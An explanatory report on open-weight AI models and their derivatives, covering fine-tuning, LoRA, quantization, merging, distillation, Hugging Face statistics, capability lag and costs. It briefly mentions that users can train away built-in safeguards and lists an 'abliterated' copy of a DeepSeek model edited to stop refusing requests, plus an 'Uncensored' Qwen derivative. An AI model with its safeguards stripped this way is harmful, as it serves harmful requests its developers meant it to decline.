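# Open-weight AI models and their derivatives: how they are made, how they spread and which base models they depend on

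## What is an open-weight model, and what counts as a derivative?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, usually called weights, are numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. A typical language model has billions of them. Developers find the weights by training the model. A program repeatedly runs text through the model, compares its prediction with what came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The final weights are saved as a set of files. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes a model as the architecture (the plan of the calculation), the weights that fill in the plan, and the code that runs it; the architecture and code can do very little without the weights.

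Most of the strongest models are closed. Their developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. Some companies offer both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI sells access to its GPT-5 models through an API, but in August 2025 it also published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b.

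Someone who holds the weights can do things that an API customer can't. They can run the model on their own machines, so their prompts and documents stay there, and they can run it without a network connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. Someone with the weights can also study them, change them, and pass the changed version on if the licence allows. They can keep using the same version for as long as they like, whereas a company that sells API access can change the model, withdraw it or raise the price.

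The developer gives up control in exchange. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Users can also undo the built-in safeguards by training the model further. Users, in turn, take on the work of running the model. In a survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 27% of about 1,400 developers named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Many people therefore pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them instead of downloading it.

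### Why "open-weight" is weaker than "open source"

People often use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably, but "open source" is the stricter term. The Open Source Initiative's definition for AI requires four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. For an ordinary program, people need the source code to exercise those freedoms fully. For a trained model, the definition requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information".

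That last item is a description of the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It has to cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and list where to get any data that is public or for sale. The developer doesn't have to release all the data. Some people think this is too lenient, because nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model without all its training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that privacy and copyright law often forbid sharing data that is legal to train on, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

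Even the lenient version is more than prominent developers provide. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the definition asks for. It can be done. Mozilla's own introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together, and when volunteers tried out the draft definition on older models, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed. But these fully open models aren't the ones with the most users. Half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report do carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which adds that this doesn't make them open-source AI. A permissive licence covers the files that the developer chose to publish, and the training data is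 usually not among them. (Other open-weight models have licences that restrict use.)

Anyone building on such a model can adapt its weights, but without the training recipe they can't remove a suspect dataset and retrain the model, or make the next generation themselves by the same method. They have to wait for the original developer to do either.

### From one model to many

A derivative is a model made by changing, compressing or extending the weights of an existing model, called its base model, or by combining the weights of several. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, passes on behaviour without copying weights, so it doesn't by itself make a derivative.

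A model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, begins as a pretrained model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Developers sometimes publish this stage separately. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists DeepSeek-V3-Base, from December 2024. The developer then trains the model further on sample conversations and on tasks with checkable answers until it follows instructions. The result is the chat version, which is what most users mean when they name a model.

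DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has 763 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone fill 763 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. So other people make compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely. ISTA-DASLab, a research group in Austria, published one in GGUF, a file format for programs that run models on local machines. On 28 October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models*, the public listing of the largest hub for downloading AI models, showed 1.38 million downloads for this copy and 117,000 for the original. An account called orcarouter offered an "abliterated" version, whose weights were edited so that the model stops refusing requests. That version had 27,100 downloads.

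Other derivatives specialise in a particular job. The same listing included Qwen3.5-4B-3D-Coder, which, judging by its name, is a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family tuned to write code for 3D graphics. Large companies also make specialised derivatives. Apple's FastFrames-L, a text-to-video model built on the open model Wan2.1-T2V-14B, ranked third among the hub's trending models on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent model tops Hugging Face trending list with score of 316* (2026).

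Derivatives can have derivatives, and a single file can combine several kinds of change. One entry on the October listing was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B whose name has more than a dozen parts, including "Uncensored", "CODER" and "GGUF". It had 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for the original.

### What a repository contains

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, which is essentially a folder with its own web page. The folder holds the weights, often split into several files because of their size, along with a configuration file that describes the architecture and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model reads. An adapter is a small set of added weights that works only together with its base model. Its repository needs only a small file for those weights and a pointer to the base model.

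The web page displays a description called the model card. The card's source file begins with a block of labelled fields for software to read. One of them, "base_model", names the repository that the model was made from. The publisher can also state whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. These entries link the millions of files into family trees, and researchers rely heavily on them. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the adoption of open models, uses Hugging Face's public data on downloads and on which models serve as bases for fine-tuning. However, publishers fill in the "base_model" field themselves, so it can be empty or wrong.

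The October listing counted 3,192,960 public models on the hub. Hugging Face's autumn report, published on 30 November 2026, gives the total as more than 3 million models, along with a million datasets and 1.5 million hosted applications, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report. More than 170,000 of the models derive from Qwen. The number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, about 2,500 a day, as 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reported from Hugging Face's summer edition. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds.

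The total is a poor measure of use, though. According to the summer report, 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 all-time downloads. Many are probably experiments, backups or near-duplicates.

### How open-weight models compare with closed ones

The gap between closed and open-weight models is usually expressed as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. In late 2026 this lag is a few months, but the figure depends a good deal on how one measures it.

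Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lag the best closed models by four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. This is a generous test, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

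Hugging Face's autumn report puts the lag at two to five months, citing a composite ranking by AI World. Its estimate differs from Epoch's partly because they use different tests and dates, and partly because they summarise different things. Epoch follows whichever open model is best on each day and averages the lag across a five-month period. Hugging Face gives a range across several leading open models, each paired with a closed model that had earlier reached a similar score. Epoch's average of four months falls within that range, so I wouldn't call it a disagreement.

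The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were released on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. Unlike a figure taken on release day, a daily average like Epoch's includes this waiting time between releases. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

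All of these numbers may make open models look somewhat better than they are compared with closed ones. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their makers tune harder for the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models, and indexes can't include those that nobody outside the company has tested.

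The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October 2026. The gap can be much larger in science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while most of the open models tested scored below 10%. Open models come closest in software engineering. On the DeepSWE test, the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 70%, and the leading model solved 74%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *are open models catching up* that this is a real change, because nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

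Open-weight models are also cheaper to use, though estimates of the difference vary. Hosting companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Claude Fable 5 lists at $50 per million tokens of output, about eleven times the $4.40 listed for GLM-5.2. But models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so the cost of a finished task is a better guide. On DeepSWE, Hugging Face's report puts the average cost per task at $3.99 for GLM-5.3 and $13.41 for Claude Fable 5, or about 3.4 times as much. *GLM-5.3 vs Claude Fable 5* (Blanco, 2026) gives the same figure for GLM-5.3 but $21.63 for Claude Fable 5, or 5.4 times as much, citing a comparison by Together AI, which sells access to open models.

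In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first increase in the list price of an open model. Customers who dislike such an increase can run the same weights through another hosting company or on their own machines.

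## How is one model turned into another?

A model's weights are numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. To produce each token, a program multiplies these matrices by numbers that represent the text so far. People make derivatives by changing the weights, adding a correction to the matrices, or storing the weights less precisely. Some methods require more training, while others need only simple arithmetic.

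### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning trains all of the base model's weights further on new data. The developer needs the complete weights and a set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a good response, such as an article with its summary. As in the original training, a program adjusts every weight slightly after each batch of examples. It calculates these adjustments from the gradient, which is the direction and strength of the change in each weight that would make the right next token more probable. The result is another complete set of weights, which takes up as much space as the base and runs without it.

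The main obstacle is memory. Adam, a standard training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared. Training therefore stores four numbers per weight, including the weight itself and its current gradient. If each number takes 16 bits (two bytes), training a model with 27 billion weights requires 216 GB, compared with 54 GB for the weights alone. Intermediate results add to this, as does storing the averages at higher precision, which many training programs do.

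Hu, Shen and colleagues reported in *LoRA* (2021) that fine-tuning GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, took 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory. Each fine-tuned copy took up 350 gigabytes of storage, so a hundred copies would need 35 terabytes.

### LoRA adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the base's weights as they are and learns a correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

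W' = W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. If the developer chooses a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, which is 0.8% as many as W. Halving the rank halves this number; *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8.

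The product BA has an entry for every entry of W, so an adapter can change all 16.8 million weights, but not independently, because every row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to one task needs only simple corrections of this kind. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried, even though the matrices were 12,288 wide. On a set of language tests, the small model RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with LoRA, which trained 0.3 million weights, and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, which trained 125 million. Those tasks were narrow by today's standards, and Hu and colleagues expected harder ones to need more trainable weights.

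Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base. The program then processes examples as in full fine-tuning but updates only A and B, so it needs gradients and running averages only for those. For GPT-3, this cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is what 175 billion weights occupy at 16 bits each. Developers can reduce memory further by storing the base model's weights at 4 bits each while they train the adapter, a method called QLoRA.

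The resulting file contains only A and B for each adapted matrix. For GPT-3, with a rank of 4 and two adapted matrices per layer, the file took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for a full fine-tune. A program still needs the base's W to compute W + BA, but many adapters can share one copy of the base. A hundred GPT-3 adapters and their base take up about 354 GB, while a hundred full fine-tunes would take up about 35 TB.

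The developer can also compute W + BA once and save the result as a complete model. The file is no longer small, but the model runs without a separate base and at exactly the base's speed. Anyone who still has the adapter can subtract BA to get the original weights back.

### Quantization

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization makes a model easier to run, because it stores each weight with fewer bits. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a fivefold rise in the use of quantization among models downloaded from Hugging Face.

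The memory needed to store a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. For example, 27 billion weights take 54 GB at 16 bits each and 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the program has to round. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes how llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on local machines, does this. Its simplest 4-bit format divides the weights into blocks of 32 and chooses a scale factor s for each block. It then stores each weight w as a whole number q between −8 and 7:

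q = round(w / s)

When the model runs, the program uses s × q in place of w. Dividing a weight of 0.12 by a scale of 0.05 gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, so the model uses 0.10. With the same scale, a weight of −0.31 rounds to −6, so the model uses −0.30. Within the range of the grid, the error is at most half the scale, or 0.025 here. A single large weight forces a larger scale, and therefore a coarser grid, on the other 31 weights in its block, which is why smaller blocks usually give better quality. Each extra bit doubles the number of grid points and roughly halves the error.

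The scale factors take up space too. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 27-billion-weight model to 15.2 GB. Other formats arrange their scales differently, and some keep the most sensitive matrices at higher precision. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) lists 14.1 GB for a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The 54 GB original is too large for a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, but the 4-bit version fits.

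A running model also needs memory for its KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the conversation so far. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) puts the cache for Qwen3.6-27B at 65,536 bytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens adds about 6.6 GB. That is low for a model of this size, because only 16 of its 64 layers need a cache that grows with the conversation.

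Simple rounding needs only the base model's weights and an ordinary processor. More careful methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, also run some sample text through the model and use the results to limit the errors that rounding causes. Either way, the output is a complete, smaller model that runs without the base. Nobody can recover the exact original weights from it, because rounding discards information.

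Quantized models also usually generate text faster, because a machine serving one person spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and a smaller file means less to read. On Kurt's server, which had no graphics card, Llama-3.1-8B produced 2.8 tokens per second at 16 bits and 5.1 in a popular 4-bit format.

### How much quality does quantization cost?

Most models with at least several billion weights lose little performance when stored at 4 bits. Kurt tested Llama-3.1-8B on five benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. Its average score was 69.5 at 16 bits and 69.2 in a popular 4-bit format. In the most compressed 3-bit format, the average was 65.5 and the mathematics score fell by more than nine points.

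Small models lose much more. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested 76 quantized versions of models from five families. They measured how much of the original model's score above random guessing each version kept. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, quantized with GPTQ, the results were:

| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
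|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.1% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 8.4% |

Zhou and colleagues traced the errors through the models' layers to find out why size matters. Each quantized layer adds some error, and later layers can shrink or amplify it. Larger models add less error at each layer and amplify it less.

The rounding method matters as much as the number of bits per weight. At 3 bits, Qwen3-8B kept 37.9% of its performance with plain rounding but 91.2% with SPQR, which stores the weights that cause the most error when rounded at higher precision.

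For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits is generally a better choice than a smaller one at 16. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for a given total number of bits, 4-bit models answered reworded or otherwise altered questions most accurately. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found a similar result with Qwen 3.5 models on data-processing tasks. The 9-billion-weight model solved 80.0% of the tasks at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits. The 4-bit version was smaller, faster and more accurate than the 4-billion-weight model at 16 bits.

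Models can sometimes be quantized to far fewer than 4 bits. Galanti and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen3.6-27B on four coding tests. The 4-bit version scored between 2.8 points worse and 0.6 points better than the original. A one-bit version lost 2.2 to 8.3 points, but its weights took up only 3.8 GB instead of 54.7 GB. When the researchers let it try each task two to four times and used the task's own tests to pick an answer, it matched the score the original got in one try. In the Qwen3 results, by contrast, performance collapsed at 2 bits. The two studies used different models, tests and quantization methods, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to performance when it is this low.

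Quantization can also make a model's reasoning longer, which accuracy scores don't show. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B wrote 5% to 12% more reasoning on average with the better methods, and 43% more with plain rounding. On one set of reasoning problems, a 4-bit version took 292 seconds and the original took 285, even though 4-bit software typically produces each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. With two of the methods at 3 bits, the reasoning became almost four times as long.

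Some quantized copies perform badly. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions about patient records correctly at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, while its peak memory use fell from 148 GB to 54 GB. At 8 bits, however, it answered only 65.1% correctly. More bits should mean smaller errors, so the likely cause is the particular 8-bit scheme or the software that ran it. Users therefore can't assume that a copy is good because another with fewer bits works well, and need to test the one they plan to use.

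Developers can reduce the loss in quality from rounding by training the model to tolerate it, a method called quantization-aware training. Google trained Gemma 3 for about 5,000 more steps while simulating the rounding, with the unquantized model's output probabilities as the target. Yvinec and Culliton report that this removed 54% of the damage to the model's ability to predict text. In June 2026, Google released Gemma 4 models made this way in five sizes, Android Authority reported. The extra training takes far more computing than rounding a finished model.

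### Merging

Suppose one fine-tune of a model is good at mathematics and another is good at French. Someone who wants both skills in one model can often get them by arithmetic on the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the base's weights from each fine-tune's weights and call the difference a task vector. They then add the task vectors to the base. With a separate multiplier for each one, as in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), the formula is

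W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀) + …

Here W₀ is the base, W₁ and W₂ are the fine-tunes, and each λ sets how strongly to apply one fine-tune's changes. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in the mathematics model and 0.47 in the French one. With both λ values at 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. With both at 0.5, the formula gives the average of the two fine-tunes, 0.515.

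Merging needs no training, although people usually try several values of λ on test questions and keep the best. The result is a single model that is the same size as each parent and runs without the base or the fine-tunes.

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, so adding one moves the model very little along the direction of another. This makes the changes for one task less likely to ruin another. When they merged pairs of image classifiers from a set of eight, the merged models kept on average 98.9% of the original classifiers' accuracy. When they merged all eight, the best result was 91.2%. Subtracting a task vector can reduce a behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

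Their experiment with other people's models gave a smaller benefit. They found 427 compatible versions of the language model T5 on Hugging Face and added the most helpful one to each of four models they had fine-tuned themselves. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6.

Newer merging methods are designed to reduce conflicts between task vectors. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes two common ones. For each weight, TIES chooses whether the merged change should be positive or negative, then leaves out changes with the opposite sign. DARE randomly drops some of each fine-tune's changes before adding them.

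### Why merging needs a common ancestor

If two models have different architectures, their matrices have different shapes and can't be added entry by entry. Even if two models have the same architecture, merging them normally fails when their developers trained them separately from different random starting weights.

Each layer of a network contains many units, which each compute one number and pass it on. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) explain in *Git Re-Basin* that the order of the units within a layer doesn't matter. Swapping two units and making the matching swap in the next layer's weights leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. Which unit does which job depends on chance events in training.

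A small example shows how this affects averaging. Model 1 takes two numbers, x and y. Its first unit holds x, its second holds y, and its last step subtracts the second from the first, which gives x − y. Model 2 swaps the units, so the first holds y and the second holds x. Its last step subtracts the first from the second, which also gives x − y. Averaging the two models' weights makes both units hold (x + y)/2. In the last step, each unit has a weight of +1 in one model and −1 in the other, so both weights average to zero. The merged model therefore outputs zero for every input, even though both original models compute x − y.

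Real networks have far more possible orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues estimate about 10 to the power 3,498 for a simple network with three layers of 512 units. Two separate training runs are therefore very unlikely to put matching units in the same places, and *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports that averaging the resulting models gives "strongly deteriorated accuracy".

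Fine-tunes of one base avoid this because they start with every unit in the same place and their weights change only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir compare models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Fine-tunes that people merge typically score 0.99 or more with each other. A LoRA adapter depends on its base for the same reason. It would load on an unrelated model with matrices of the same shape, but it would apply its corrections to the wrong units.

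Ainsworth and colleagues partly solved this problem with programs that reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. For two separately trained classifiers of small images, the averaged network then predicted about as well as the originals. On the larger ImageNet collection, reordering recovered only part of the performance lost by averaging. They tested small networks and image classifiers, so their results don't show that anyone could merge, for example, a Llama model with a Qwen model. Those two also differ in architecture, which reordering can't fix.

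### Distillation

In distillation, one model, called the student, is trained on the outputs of another, called the teacher. In the simplest form, the developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves its answers, and fine-tunes the student on them. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so the teacher can be a closed model.

The best-known example of distillation is DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 together with six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made these by fine-tuning existing models from the Qwen and Llama families on reasoning and answers that R1 had generated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B therefore has Llama's architecture, and its weights are Llama's plus the changes from this training.

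These models contain none of R1's weights. During fine-tuning, a program computes each change to the student's weights from their current values and the training text, so the same text typed by a person would have produced exactly the same weights. Comparing weights can therefore show that the model descends from Llama, but not that R1 was involved. Bin Adil and Aamir, whose software looks for a model's parents in its weights, say that distillation is invisible to this kind of analysis "by construction".

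In this report's terms, the 70-billion-weight model is a derivative of Llama and a distillation of R1. Its family tree on a hub would show only the link to Llama, unless the publisher mentions R1. A developer can also distil into a student that starts from random weights, which then has no base model.

A developer with access to the teacher's output probabilities can give the student more information per token. A saved answer contains only the tokens that the teacher chose. The probabilities might show that, for one token, the teacher gave "Paris" 90%, "Lyon" 6% and everything else 4%, and the student can learn to match these numbers. This is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Google's quantization-aware training of Gemma is a special case, in which the unquantized model is the teacher and the version with simulated rounding is the student.

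### The methods compared

People often combine these methods. The Finnish study, for instance, included quantized copies of DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-weight Llama. The table shows each method separately, for a base model with 27 billion weights at 16 bits each.

| Method | Computing needed | Size of the resulting file | Does it need the base to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Training, with at least 216 GB of memory when using Adam | 54 GB | No |
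| LoRA adapter | Training, with 54 GB for the base and a little more for the adapter (less if the base is quantized) | About 0.4 GB for an adapter with 0.8% as many weights as the base | Yes, unless someone adds it into the base's weights and saves all 54 GB |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Arithmetic on an ordinary processor; further training for the quantization-aware kind | 13.5 GB, plus scale factors | No |
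| Merging | Arithmetic on an ordinary processor, plus tests to choose the multipliers | 54 GB | No, but the formula uses the base's weights to make the merge |
| Distillation | Running the teacher to produce training text, then training the student | Depends on the student, not the teacher | It never needs the teacher; it needs the student's base only if the training produced an adapter |

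## Who makes derivative models, what does it cost, and who pays?

The developer of an open-weight model pays a large one-time cost to pretrain it. Making a derivative costs much less, and copying one costs almost nothing. Many people can therefore afford to make derivatives, but few can charge for them, because others can usually make similar ones just as cheaply.

### What pretraining costs

Developers usually estimate the cost of training by multiplying the number of GPU hours by the hourly rental price of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. Olmo 3.1 32B, an American model whose developer also publishes the training data and code, took about 1.376 million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. At $2 an hour, that comes to $2.75 million, the figure given in *Olmo 3* (2025). That much computing takes about eight weeks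 on 1,024 GPUs.

At the same price, the 2.1 million hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million, and the roughly 6 million hours for Switzerland's Apertus-70B, on the newer H200 chip, would cost about $12 million. *Olmo 3* also cites $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. Smaller projects cost far less. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the whole training of that model at about 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000, and *Puro-2B* (2026) reports training a very small model on consumer graphics cards for no more than $5,090.

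These figures exclude salaries, data and most of the experiments that come before the final run. For one stage of fine-tuning, the Olmo team tried four settings of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Each trial used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, so the four took 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues from DeepSeek's example that closed labs' enormous training budgets were never technically necessary. The $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 covers only GPU time for the final version, so it can't support so strong a claim. The largest open models have also grown. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

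### What a derivative costs

The most expensive derivatives involve further pretraining. The makers of Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, a version of Llama for Southeast Asian languages, trained it on another 200 billion tokens before teaching it to follow instructions. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 76,160 GPU-hours for this, or about $152,000 at $2 an hour. Apertus, which has the same number of weights but was trained from scratch, took almost 80 times as many GPU-hours.

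The guide also lists a 9-billion-weight SEA-LION model at 1,350 GPU-hours. That probably covers the instruction training alone, because training a model of that size on 200 billion tokens would take more than twice as many GPU-hours even if the chips ran at their theoretical top speed.

Most fine-tuning jobs are much smaller. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, sells fine-tuning by the token through a service called Tinker. Its *Models & Pricing* lists prices per million training tokens of $0.44 for Qwen3-8B, $4.10 for Qwen3.8-27B and $32 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A job with 50 million training tokens, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examples each used a few times, would therefore cost $22, $205 or $1,600 respectively.

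Tinker can charge so little partly because it trains only LoRA adapters, which can share one copy of the base model. Renting a GPU directly can be even cheaper. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that the $22 job would cost about $4.55 on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, at $1.30 an hour. This assumes that the customer already has working training code and keeps the chip busy. Huynh estimates that Tinker is usually cheaper if the chip is idle more than about half the time. Huynh's employer, Beam, rents out A100s.

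Quantized copies have no standard price because their makers mostly produce them on machines they already own or rent. Even a careful quantization method that took eight hours on an A100 would cost only about $10 in rental.

| Job | Approximate cost of computing |
|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million |
| Training Olmo 3.1 32B | $2.75 million |
| Training EngGPT2 | €500,000 |
| Adapting Llama 70B to Southeast Asian languages | $152,000 |
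| Adapter for Qwen3.8-27B on Tinker, 50 million tokens | $205 |
| Adapter for Qwen3-8B on Tinker, 50 million tokens | $22 |
| Quantized copy, assuming eight hours on a rented A100 | $10 |

For a small fine-tune, the training examples can easily cost more than the computing. Writing 10,000 examples by hand at five minutes each takes more than 800 hours. Distillation avoids most of this work, and large developers use it too. Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its model Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

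### When is a fine-tuned open model cheaper than a closed one?

Suppose a firm wants to extract names, dates and amounts from invoices. Each invoice is 2,000 tokens long and each answer is 200. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in October 2026, according to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026). At those prices, the firm would pay 0.6 cents per invoice, with no fixed cost.

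Alternatively, the firm could fine-tune Qwen3-8B for $22 and run it on a rented A100. At $1.30 an hour around the clock, the GPU costs $949 a month. Someone also has to maintain the system and check its answers, so suppose that this takes $4,000 of staff time a month. The total is $4,949 a month, however many invoices arrive, until the GPU is full. The two options cost the same when

number of invoices × $0.006 = $4,949

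which gives about 825,000 invoices a month. Below that the closed model is cheaper. At 2 million invoices, the closed model costs $12,000 and the open one saves the firm about $7,000 a month. One GPU should cope, because 2 million invoices come to about 6 million tokens an hour. Huynh estimates that an A100 can train an 8-billion-weight model on 14 million tokens an hour, and training takes more computation per token than reading a document does.

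The result depends heavily on which closed model the firm would otherwise use. The table shows the same calculation for two other models listed in OpenAI's *Pricing*.

| Closed model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per invoice | Invoices per month at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 3 cents | 165,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.6 cents | 825,000 |
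| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.064 cents | 7.7 million |

The right comparison is with the cheapest closed model that does the job well enough. If a small fine-tuned model can read the invoices, a small closed one quite possibly can too, and then few firms have the volume to justify running their own. (At 7.7 million invoices, the firm might also need a second GPU, which would raise the threshold further.)

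The $22 for fine-tuning hardly matters in any of these cases. Staff time and idle time matter much more. Without the cost of staff time, the threshold for GPT-6 Sol falls to 158,000 invoices. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a study in which a million output tokens from the same type of H100 hardware cost from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how many requests the hardware received.

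Firms may choose open or closed models for reasons other than cost. According to AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026), companies increasingly pay extra for closed models because of their reliability, their handling of long documents and tools, and their legal protection, rather than for raw capability. But a firm that wants its own fine-tune has fewer closed options than before, because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users. Existing customers pay $25 per million tokens to train GPT-4.1 and 50% more than the ordinary price to run the result. They also lose the fine-tuned model when OpenAI retires its base model. Tinker retires models too, but its customers can download their adapters and run them elsewhere.

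### Who makes derivatives, and why

Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring report that many of those who quantize, adapt and republish models are individuals or small collectives. Some want a model that fits on their own computer, or one that writes fiction in a style they like. Others enjoy the work or want to build a reputation. They mostly work with small base models, where a failed experiment costs a few dollars. AI World counted more than 1,700 public fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B and more than 1,100 of Google's Gemma 3 270M, which has only 270 million weights.

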